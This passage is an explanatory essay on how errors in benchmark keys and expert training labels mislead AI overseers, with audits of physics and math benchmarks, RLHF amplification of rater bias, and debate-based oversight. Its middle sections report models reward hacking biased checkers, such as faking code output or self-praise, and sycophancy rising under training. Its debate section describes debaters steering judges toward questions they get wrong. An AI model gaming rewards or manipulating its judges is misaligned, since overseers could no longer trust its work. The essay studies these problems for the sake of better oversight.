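On PHYBench, many of the rejected answers were equivalent to the key but written in a different form, and in those cases no expert had misjudged the physics. For example, the grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the key had the equal value $\sqrt6P/18$.

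HLE's faults were mostly in the questions and keys. One question asked for the ratio $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, where each $\theta$ is the angle between two stars. The key gave $-\sqrt2$. The correct answer is $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59, and the question's author had apparently made an arithmetic slip in the last line. An overseer who knows no relativity could have rejected this key, because a cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative.

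The reviewers often disagreed. Two students independently judged 84 of the 98 HLE questions and gave different verdicts on 24, which a third student settled. In 13 of those 24 cases, one student blamed the question or key and the other blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 13, at least 73 of the 98 questions would still be faulty, so these disputes can't overturn the main result. A more serious concern is that the students may have agreed because they had read the same AI review. Every student also knew that the model's answer differed from the key.

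### Why the scores rose

After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four new attempts rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of the remaining 116. The rise came entirely from the smaller number of questions, since the average number of correct answers fell slightly, from 95.5 to 91.2.

That doesn't make the higher score wrong, since a model shouldn't lose marks on a question with no valid answer. But the researchers' selection of questions guaranteed a high score, because the grader had already accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 104 of the 116 they kept. The selection may also have favoured that model over its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had almost the same score before the audit (47.0%) but was three points behind afterwards. Its average number of accepted answers fell by about seven, compared with four for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably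 in part because Claude Fable 5's answers had sometimes matched the keys of questions that the audit removed. Differences between runs could also explain some of this gap.

The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives stronger evidence because specialists checked every question, whether or not a model had failed it. One specialist reviewed each question and sketched an approach before reading the official solution. The specialists found faults in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% (30 or 31 of 50 questions) to 87.2% (about 43 of 49). Dropping one question can't account for that increase. The score rose because the model's answers matched the keys more often after the specialists corrected the keys and clarified the wording.

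The results for CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level challenges whose official answers are secret, are harder to interpret. The reviewers worked out their own answers to 56 challenges and found faults in 21. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four.

Such faults explain little of the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's score. It officially scored 32.3% on all 70 challenges. Graded against the reviewers' answers, it scored 82.6% on the 56, before they had repaired any questions. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the official grading. But their reviewers could use AI tools if they verified the results, so some of the gap might instead come from new answers that share the model's mistakes. A separate audit by Anthropic makes the low official score less credible. After experts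 corrected 31 of the problem statements, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

### Finding suspect questions from patterns of answers

Reviewing every question is practical for a benchmark of 50 questions, but not for one of 14,000. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use patterns in models' right and wrong answers to choose which questions experts should review. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that answer one question correctly should tend to do well on the others, so a question that strong models get wrong and weak models get right is suspect.

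The argument starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, then the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly must have the form

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_i - z_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the question's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is called the *Rasch model*. It implies that a more able model has a better chance on every question, so no two questions should be negatively correlated across models.

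Suppose 80 models answer a sound question and a suspect one.

| | Marked right on suspect question | Marked wrong on suspect question |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on sound question** | 10 | 40 |
| **Wrong on sound question** | 15 | 15 |

Only a fifth of the models that got the sound question right were marked right on the suspect one, compared with half of the models that got the sound question wrong. Truong and colleagues measure this relationship with the *tetrachoric correlation*, which treats each right-or-wrong result as a cut-off applied to a hidden, continuous score and estimates how strongly the two hidden scores are correlated. Here the correlation is about −0.5. They average each question's correlations with all the others and send the questions with the lowest averages to experts.

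Truong and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks and had people review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method did best, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). Two licensed medical professionals checked the three medical benchmarks, a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment checked the two mathematics benchmarks, and one of AIR-Bench's creators checked that safety benchmark. For two sets of mostly factual questions, the reviewers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

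An earlier human review of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, had found 88 faulty questions out of 997, so 50 questions picked at random would contain four or five of those. The new method of choosing questions led the reviewer to 16 faults that the earlier review had missed.

Some of the faults the reviewers found would mislead an overseer about which model is better. A prompt in AIR-Bench used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird got better marks. In a set of clinical questions, one answer key had blood lactate falling during intense exercise. It actually rises, so a model that knew more physiology would be more likely to lose that mark.

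A low correlation can also occur when nothing is wrong with the question or its key. In a benchmark that is mostly algebra, a few questions on legal reasoning may correlate poorly with the rest because they test a different skill. Experts therefore need to confirm the fault before the overseer rejects the key.

The converse problem, in which the strongest models have learned the same mistake as the author of the key, is harder to fix. Those models will be marked right and the weaker ones wrong, so the question will look sound. Truong and colleagues warn that similarities between models can hide such faults, and recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. But even 80 models may give only as much evidence as a few independent ones, as Kohli's nine judges did.

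### Using a model as a reviewer

An AI can also read the question and key directly. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise other models' answers, and reported that the trained models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. The models also flagged errors that didn't exist, so people still had to check each one.

Mathematicians have since used AI to check their own answer keys. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. An AI review of every submission flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. The contributors who had written those questions then made 12 revisions, mostly minor, and the organisers removed three questions. Later, as stronger models attempted the benchmark, contributors corrected four more answers. Three of the new answers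 were ones GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The fourth differed from both the model's answer and the original key, so the disagreement had exposed an error even though the model was also wrong.

Stump and colleagues also describe the correction of FrontierMath, a well-known mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and developers used it to compare their best models. After an AI-assisted review in 2026, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors.

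### A key that a second panel upheld

Not every audit overturns answers. *HEART-Bench* tests whether a model can use a fictional character's memories to predict what the character would do. To build its 673 questions, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems draft a response for each character and situation. Three researchers in social cognitive science or neuroscience chose between the drafts, and a senior professor settled disagreements and edited the responses where necessary. About three quarters of the final answers began as drafts by Google's Gemini.

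A separate team of four experts then audited 176 of the questions. Three of them answered each question without seeing the key. All three picked the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. The fourth expert reviewed those 19 and upheld the key every time. If this team would have overturned more than about 1.7% of all the keys, it would probably have overturned at least one in a random sample of 176.

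This is good evidence that the first team's choices weren't careless or peculiar to its members, but both teams could have learned the same mistaken theory of how certain people behave, such as introverts. The questions may also have been easy for experts, because the wrong options were other characters' responses and an AI had removed any that were too close to the keyed answer.

For HEART-Bench, however, agreement between experts may be nearly all that anyone can check. Its characters are fictional, and the benchmark defines the right answer as the response that experts judge most consistent with the character, whereas the answer to a physics question doesn't depend on what physicists think.

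In the physics audit, the PhD students who rejected HLE's keys had training similar to that of the people who had approved them. They could still find the faults because most were slips or missing assumptions, not errors that physicists pick up from shared training. The students also had another answer to compare with the key. A second panel from the same profession can therefore catch carelessness, but not a mistaken belief that the whole profession shares.

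### What an audit of failures misses

An audit that covers only a model's failures can't find a wrong key that the model matched. On CMT-Benchmark, such an audit would have missed more than half of the faulty questions. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all four attempts on only 14 of the 50 questions. The specialists found 30 faulty questions, so the model had passed at least 16 of them at least once. It probably passed many of these by guessing an assumption the question left out, rather than by matching a wrong key, but an overseer would want to know about both kinds of fault.

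Models make mistakes that a human author could easily share. In all four attempts at an HLE question about an exploding projectile, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the centre of mass as if the fragments landed together, although they can land at different times. The question's author avoided this error. If the author had made it too, the model would have passed and the question would never have reached a reviewer.

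Correcting only the keys that a model's answers didn't match can also make its score less accurate. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong keys, and a model correctly answers 720 of the 900 questions with sound keys. On each of the other 100, it either gives the right answer and is marked wrong, or makes the same mistake as the key and is marked right.

| Score | Model is right on 70 of the 100 | Model is right on 30 of the 100 |
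|---|---|---|
| With the original key | 75% | 79% |
| After correcting keys on failed questions only | 82% | 82% |
| After correcting every wrong key | 79% | 75% |

The audit of failures produces a score of 82% in both cases, so the overseer can't use it to tell which case applies. When the model shares most of the key's errors, the original score is four points too high, and the audit, which can never lower a score, raises it by another three.

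The same problem affects the regraded HLE score. If GPT-5.6 Sol matched a wrong key in all four attempts, correcting that key would lower its 78.7% score by about 0.9 points. Correcting ten such keys among the 104 unreviewed questions would lower the score to about 70%.

HLE's organisers have continued to revise the exam. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, which it updates using internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so scores on it aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. A smaller edition, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives it 10% of the weight in an index of model ability and now lists the original exam among its older tests. How far an overseer can trust either edition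 depends partly on how its organisers found the errors. Users often notice a faulty question because a good model "failed" it, so their reports can be as one-sided as a formal audit of failures.

### Blind audits that include passed questions

An overseer can avoid this problem by mixing questions that models got right with ones they got wrong, and not telling the reviewers which are which. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues did this in *BioEVAL* (2026) with a bioengineering benchmark written by 22 research groups. They shuffled together the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and the 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly, then asked experts from 17 groups to judge them.

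| | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 hardest questions for the models** | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| **20 questions every model passed** | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Model failures were a good guide to faulty questions. The reviewers wanted changes to 16 of the 20 hardest, often citing ambiguous wording or a second defensible answer. They also wanted changes to five, or a quarter, of the questions that every model had passed. Ye and colleagues withheld all 21 suspect questions from scoring, so their audit could take marks away from models as well as remove unfair failures.

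These figures don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the 40 questions came from the two extremes. To estimate that rate, an overseer should draw the questions at random from those the model passed and, separately, from those it failed. If there are $N_P$ passed and $N_F$ failed questions, and reviewers find $p$ faults in a sample of $n_P$ passed questions and $f$ faults in a sample of $n_F$ failed ones, the estimated number of faulty questions is

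$$N_P\frac{p}{n_P}+N_F\frac{f}{n_F}.$$

Suppose a model passed 750 questions and failed 250, and reviewers check 50 of each. They find 3 faulty questions among those the model passed and 30 among those it failed. Applying each sample's fault rate to its full group gives an estimate of 45 + 150 = 195 faulty questions, or 19.5% of the benchmark. The simple average of the two rates would be 33%, which is too high because failed questions make up half of the sample but only a quarter of the benchmark.

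The estimate for the passed questions is less certain. Finding 3 faults in 50 questions is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 17%, or 10 to 124 faulty questions out of 750. An overseer may therefore need to review more of the passed questions than the few faults found there seem to justify.

Hiding the model's results takes some care, because reviewers who see a key beside a different answer can infer that the model failed the question. Ideally they would solve each question before seeing any answer, but this can take hours for a research-level problem. A quicker option is to show two unlabelled answers to every question, one of them from the key. The other is the model's answer if the model failed the question, and can be a plausible wrong answer from a weaker model if it passed. Reviewers should also be free to reject both answers, since the Leipzig mathematicians found a case in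 which the key and the model were wrong in different ways.

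## What a shared error does to a model trained on it

Unlike a wrong answer key, which affects only a model's score, a wrong training label changes the model itself. Training makes the kinds of answers that raters approve of more common, whether or not they are good. A shared error in a few of the experts' labels can therefore affect a much larger fraction of the trained model's answers.

### How training enlarges a small bias

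*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which raters would normally choose two responses equally often, but a bias raises one response's share to 53%. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the favoured response a lead of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points. Random errors would favour each response equally often, so they would give neither a lead.

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process, in which the trained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

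$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ is the optimisation strength. Suppose a model starts out giving confident and cautious answers equally often, the two kinds are equally good, and the raters' bias gives confident answers the 0.12-point lead.

| Strength of optimisation ($\beta$) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
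|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of confident answers** | 50% | 53% | 65% | 77% | 97% |

At $\beta=1$ the model reproduces the raters' bias, and at $\beta=30$ it has almost stopped giving cautious answers. The effect would be much weaker if cautious answers were clearly better and the raters noticed, since a one-point lead in quality outweighs 0.12 for style. Training would also have little to amplify if the model almost never gave confident answers beforehand.

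Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When the researchers sampled more answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The experiment doesn't show whether rater bias produced the higher scores for agreement, or which raters were biased if it did.

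### Flipping labels at random

Wu, whose study of swapped choices appeared earlier, also measured how wrong labels affect reward models. The labels came from crowd workers who had compared about 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels at random and trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

The *reward margin* is the average lead that a reward model gives to the response people preferred. It halved when Wu had flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks as people did, changed much less. These are the results for the smaller model:

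| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points, to chance | 44% |

The margin can shrink without accuracy falling because random flips weaken preferences long before they reverse them. If 90% of raters prefer one response, flipping a fraction $f$ of the labels lowers that response's share to $0.9-0.8f$. At $f=19\%$, the share is about 75% and the margin has halved from 2.2 to 1.1 points, but the better response still leads, and it continues to lead until half the labels are flipped.

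An overseer who checks only accuracy would also miss changes that cancel out. At 10% flips, the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently but lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean labels would probably change some rankings too.

The effect of labelling errors also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Wu flipped 30% of labels in two further ways, either on the pairs with the largest margins or on the close pairs, those with the smallest. Flipping the largest-margin pairs changed 23% of the smaller model's rankings, while flipping the close pairs changed 40%, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Wu also found that AI judges accepted a false record of their choice more readily when their first preference was weak, so real labelling errors may cluster on close pairs.

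Wu argues that errors on clear pairs do less damage because close pairs supply most of the learning signal. The loss function supports this when labels are correct, since its gradient on the scores has a size of 0.5 for a tied pair and 0.12 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by two points. But flipping the label on the second pair raises its gradient to 0.88, so the loss function alone would not predict that errors on clear pairs do less damage. The finding needs repeating on larger models and other data.

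The last test was *best-of-N* selection, generating several answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward model trained on unflipped labels to judge the winners. With unflipped labels, selection raised the quality score by 0.335. With half the labels flipped, selection barely raised quality, but the corrupted reward model's scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. A rising score is not evidence that selection is working, because the highest of 64 random numbers will nearly always exceed the highest of four.

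Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much random error a model can tolerate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made a quarter of the training labels arbitrary and found that an 8-billion-parameter reward model still performed competitively. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) went on to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, which Wu did not. With 30% of labels flipped, the chatbot won 48.7% of comparisons, down from 74.3% with clean labels, and its quality fell late in training. Both that study and Wu's used another reward model to judge quality, so neither confirms the damage with fresh human ratings.

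### Errors that follow a pattern

Random label errors affect a reward model differently from a bias that experts share. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, each preference the reward model learns weakens slightly and almost none reverse. If the same number of errors all concern children's doses, because the physicians who labeled the data learned an outdated rule, the model learns the wrong preference on every such question and the right one everywhere else. Its accuracy on new labels from the same physicians won't fall, since those labels contain the same errors.

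*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and patterned errors. The researchers trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program, rather than human raters, decided which answers earned a reward, and the researchers built faults into it. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. Approving wrong answers that contained a particular word did much more harm, and the amount of harm depended on the word.

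*Checking the Checkers*, a review by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes a model that learned to solve 85.6% of sums when an accurate program graded its answers. When the program instead approved every answer containing "Certainly", the model's success rate levelled off at 64.3%. When the program approved every answer containing "python", the rate fell to 0.6%. The model could open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but to include "python" it began writing imitation computer code and inventing the output, so the reward reinforced a way of answering that got sums wrong.

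Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from how common a rewarded habit is before training and from its *conditional advantage*, which measures whether answers with the habit are truly better or worse than average:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing habit $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is how far answer $y$'s correct reward lies above or below the average for the same question, in standard deviations. Common habits with a negative $C$ tended to cause collapse, and those with a positive $C$ tended to stop progress early. Rare habits with a negative $C$ usually died out before the faulty reward could reinforce them.

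A program with a lower error rate can even do more harm. In one test, the program accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. When the researchers changed it to accept such errors in only one direction, it approved fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. An overseer who compared the two versions by their initial error rates would have chosen the more harmful one.

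Wrongly rejecting good answers was less damaging. When the program rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. By analogy, if physicians wrongly failed any answer that omitted "see a doctor", the model might add the phrase everywhere but keep its medical knowledge. If they failed every answer in some area of medicine, the model could never earn a reward there and couldn't learn from those answers.

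Using an accurate checker on one step in ten was enough to undo most of the damage when progress had only levelled off. Preventing collapse required an accurate checker on every second step, and even then the models generally kept the rewarded habit alongside correct work.

### Biased judges of medical answers

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on open-ended tasks, including HealthBench's medical conversations. An AI judge scored each response against the criteria, and a second judge added a bonus if the response had some irrelevant feature. A small model was trained on these scores and then tested on HealthBench.

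| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 |
| Judge with no added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

All three biases reduced the benefit of training, and the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was before training. Across two kinds of task, the model exploited six of the eight biases that Wang and colleagues added. It began exploiting them between training steps 68 and 478, and it began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. The other two biases rewarded features that were probably too rare for the model to discover in time. A short trial run may therefore miss a bias that would harm the model in a longer one.

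Those bonuses were large and artificial, whereas *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied the mistakes that a weak AI grader makes by itself. Before training, 10.3% of the grader's marks on medical answers were approvals that most of a panel of three stronger models rejected. During training, the grader began marking more criteria as met. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these new approvals at first and 65% by the end. The grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off.

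A stronger grader mostly solved that problem: 15–21% of new medical approvals were rejected, with no upward trend. But it exposed a second problem, which was that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise. If experts agree on a rubric that leaves out something important, applying that rubric more carefully won't correct the omission.

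*Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that models trained on the combined scores of several AI judges still inherit the judges' shared biases. Its method discards the responses the judges disagree on most, which could remove a case where one judge spots a danger that the others miss.

Not every patterned error grows during training. In one of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, faulty software tests approved some wrong programs, but the share of such approvals did not rise over 800 training steps. In another, researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained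 a model used one from the Qwen family. It also concerns automated checkers rather than panels of human experts.

### Errors that reviewers don't notice

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper concerns AI systems that do safety research, where reviewers often can't tell whether a conclusion is right, and it offers an argument rather than an experiment.

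Training can reduce the share of a model's faults that experts catch, even if hidden faults don't become more common. Suppose ten of every 100 answers are faulty, and experts would notice nine of the faults and miss one. If training eliminates eight of the nine noticeable faults, two faulty answers remain, one of which the experts will miss. The model is much better, but the experts now catch only half of its faults instead of 90%. An overseer who tested the experts only on the untrained model's answers would therefore overestimate how well they can check the trained model. If the experts also prefer answers with the hidden fault, training will make that fault more common.

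### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Debate is a proposed method of training AI systems on questions people can't easily judge. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judges the argument or some small part of it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions people will be asked, an assumption that would fail if the judges shared a bias.

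A weaker assumption is that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and nobody knows which ones. A debate can allow for those errors. One system, the advocate, defends a claim, and the other, the critic, attacks it. The critic gets a rule for rejecting human answers, which may cover at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in an agreed pool. Whenever the debate relies on the human answer to a question the rule covers, the critic may replace that answer with any other. The advocate wins only if the argument still holds.

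For example, suppose a pool has 1,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so the critic can reject ten answers. The advocate claims a drug is safe and cites 25 case reports, each of which a physician has judged favourable. If the claim needs a majority of the reports to be favourable, it survives, because the critic can reverse only ten of the 25 judgments. With 15 reports it would fail, as would any claim that depends on a single judgment.

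This works because the critic could have chosen any set of answers within the limit, including the set that is actually wrong. An argument that holds for every possible choice must also hold for the physicians' actual errors. That guarantee requires a critic with unlimited ability, and a real one might never find the damaging set. The critic also couldn't write out a list covering millions of questions. Instead, a frozen copy of the critic could decide whether to reject each answer, and a random sample of questions from the pool could be used to check whether it rejected too many.

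Choosing the pool of questions is harder. Experts might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the experts, and might learn to pick ones where a wrong answer helps them win. If 30% of their questions come from that 1%, the experts will be wrong on 30% of what they are asked. Debaters might also learn to sway the judge by style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical techniques moved the verdicts of 369 lay participants in debates about detective stories by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them.

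Using the pool of normal questions makes the assumption easier to believe but can make the test impossible to pass. In a pool of a million questions, 1% is 10,000, which may include every question relevant to the drug. The critic could then reject all the evidence, and even a sound argument would lose. Using the questions that trained debaters ask, which developers can observe, keeps the number of answers the critic may reject in proportion to the number of questions asked. But the experts' good record on ordinary questions is no reason to think that they are wrong on only 1% of the debaters' questions.

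A more basic objection is that nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers, and on many important questions human judgment is the best evidence available. An overseer could give a sample of questions to a larger team with more expertise and time, then count how often it overturns the original answers, but this would miss any error that the second team shares. Extra research doesn't always help either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), lay people who checked an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

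Alternatively, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That would show how many errors debate can tolerate and still be useful, but not how many the experts make.

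## What entitles a non-expert to overrule experts

The critic in such a debate can reject any answers within its limit without giving grounds. A human overseer who refuses the agreed judgment of physicians or lawyers does need grounds, and usually knows less about the field than they do. The argument for letting the overseer refuse anyway has three premises:

1. People without expertise can see some of the faults in a consensus.
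2. The overseer can detect those faults more accurately than the experts avoid them.
3. Acting on the faults costs less than leaving them.

### Whether the premises hold

Outsiders can see some faults, such as the answer key that gave a negative value for a ratio that can't be negative. But an apparent fault may reflect expertise that the overseer doesn't recognise. For example, a panel of lawyers might approve a clause in one contract and reject the same clause in another because the contracts fall under the laws of different countries. An overseer who didn't know the reason would see a contradiction.

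The overseer can answer this objection by asking the lawyers what distinguishes the contracts. If they name the governing law, the overseer can read the contracts to confirm that it differs, without knowing either country's law. If nobody can name a difference, the contradiction is a reason to look again, though not proof of an error.

Some philosophers doubt that lay people can judge between experts. *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts* (Boaz Miller, 2016) describes Scott Brewer's argument that a juror who hears two equally qualified experts disagree often has no basis for preferring one, so the choice is arbitrary. Miller replies that a judge can assess the state of a scientific community without assessing the science. For example, finding out who paid for a study takes the same ordinary judgment that courts use to decide whether someone took "reasonable care". This reply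 covers some faults better than others. An overseer can find out that every member of a panel trained at one hospital, but not whether the hospital taught them something false.

The premise about accuracy is the hardest to defend. Experts who agree are often right, so even a good check will flag many correct labels. Suppose 50 of a panel's 1,000 agreed yes-or-no labels are wrong, and the overseer's check flags 60% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 30 wrong labels and 95 correct ones. Reversing all 125 would increase the number of errors from 50 to 115.

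But an overseer can reject a label without reversing it. If the overseer instead sends the 125 labels to reviewers who judge them correctly, the errors fall from 50 to 20. The premise is therefore the right standard for an overseer who wants to substitute a different answer, but too strict for one who only wants a second look. To meet it in this example, the check would have to flag fewer than about 3% of the correct labels.

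Overseers may also look harder for faults in judgments they dislike. For example, a developer eager to release a model has an interest in finding that its safety experts were confused. Overseers can limit this bias by choosing the checks before they see the labels and applying them to every judgment, whether or not they like it.

The developer must pay for each review and may lose sound labels. Raters who keep getting items back may also start giving the answers they think the overseer wants. But leaving an error the raters share uncorrected can be worse, because training can spread it. The balance between these risks depends on how much harm is done while the question stays open. Holding back a label about a drug dose usually does little harm, whereas South Africa's delay in providing HIV drugs was disastrous.

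### When shared knowledge explains an agreement

Before looking for faults in a consensus, an overseer can ask how much deference it deserves. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that a consensus deserves trust when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it, which means ruling out three other explanations.

People may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels of radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject. People may also agree on something true by luck, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch. A shared prejudice or misleading evidence may also lead everyone to the same error and leave them little chance of noticing it, which Miller calls *epistemic misfortune*.

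Miller gives three conditions that together make these explanations unlikely:

- *Social calibration.* The people who agree mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same basic standards of evidence. A 1994 United Nations conference on population produced an agreed document, but by one account the delegates could interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" in different ways.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence.* Different kinds of evidence, such as animal experiments and studies of patients, all seem to support the conclusion, and nobody has ignored or suppressed evidence against it.
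- *Social diversity.* The people who agree differ in background and interests, including who funds them.

Miller defends the diversity condition with a thought experiment in which scientists agree that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and several kinds of study support them. We then learn that tobacco companies helped fund every study. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

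Suppose ten physicians who work for the same AI developer agree that an answer about chest pain meets a criterion in a shared rubric. The rubric helps them apply the same standard if they all read the criterion the same way. But if the rubric requires advice to call an ambulance, they may approve the answer simply because it contains that advice. Their agreement is then good evidence that the answer meets the rubric, but weak evidence that the advice suits the patient.

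Whether the physicians meet the consilience condition depends on how they reached their verdicts. If one relied on a clinical trial and another on records of missed heart attacks, their agreement combines two kinds of evidence. It doesn't combine different kinds of evidence if all ten read only the answer and the rubric.

Recruiting physicians of different ages and specialties doesn't remove the influence of the developer that employs them all, just as recruiting both smokers and non-smokers wouldn't help if tobacco companies paid them all. This influence matters most when the developer would gain from a particular verdict and the raters know which one. The overseer can test for it by having some physicians with no ties to the developer judge the same items.

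A panel that fails all three conditions may still be right. Miller stresses that failing them means only that the agreement adds no support beyond the members' own reasons. An overseer might then treat the ten physicians as one, but even one physician knows more about chest pain than the overseer does. Miller's test can therefore show that a consensus deserves less deference, but the overseer also needs evidence of a specific fault to reject a label.

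### Objections to Miller's conditions

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed a simpler test. If a large group agrees without coercion, and its members share no bias or interest that could explain the agreement, then they probably agree because they know something. Many separate biases are unlikely to push everyone towards the same view.

Miller's counterexample is the belief, held for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the theory that bacteria caused them, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies profited from long-term use of antacids. These unrelated influences all favoured the same mistake. Raters could likewise approve an overcautious answer for different bad reasons, such as a lawyer's fear of lawsuits and a physician's memory of one missed diagnosis.

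Jacob Stegenga objects to the diversity condition. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* (2019), Stegenga thinks diversity is useful only as a way to get the evidence properly considered. He thinks rigorous methods can do this without diversity, and that too much of it gets in the way. In a later book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), Miller replies that a uniform group may not know what it is missing. Stegenga's view fits some rating tasks well. If a calculation can settle whether a dose exceeds the legal limit, adding a physician from another country achieves little. Miller's reply is stronger when nobody knows what the panel might have overlooked.

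In the 2024 book, Miller also accepts that how a group reached agreement matters. The historian Naomi Oreskes asks, for example, whether dissenters had ample opportunity to be heard. A panel whose members lose work when they disagree would do badly by that standard. Miller adds that unanimity among scientists is a reason for suspicion, since even compelling evidence should leave some people unpersuaded.

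Miller warns lay people against weighing the scientific evidence themselves, because they lack the training and there is too much of it for even a specialist to weigh alone. But officials have a duty to question advice. In early 2020, the British government's scientific advisers agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the UK, and ministers initially followed them. Two parliamentary committees later criticised the ministers for not challenging this view. Miller agrees with the criticism, while granting that the committees had hindsight.

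### Bolam and Bolitho

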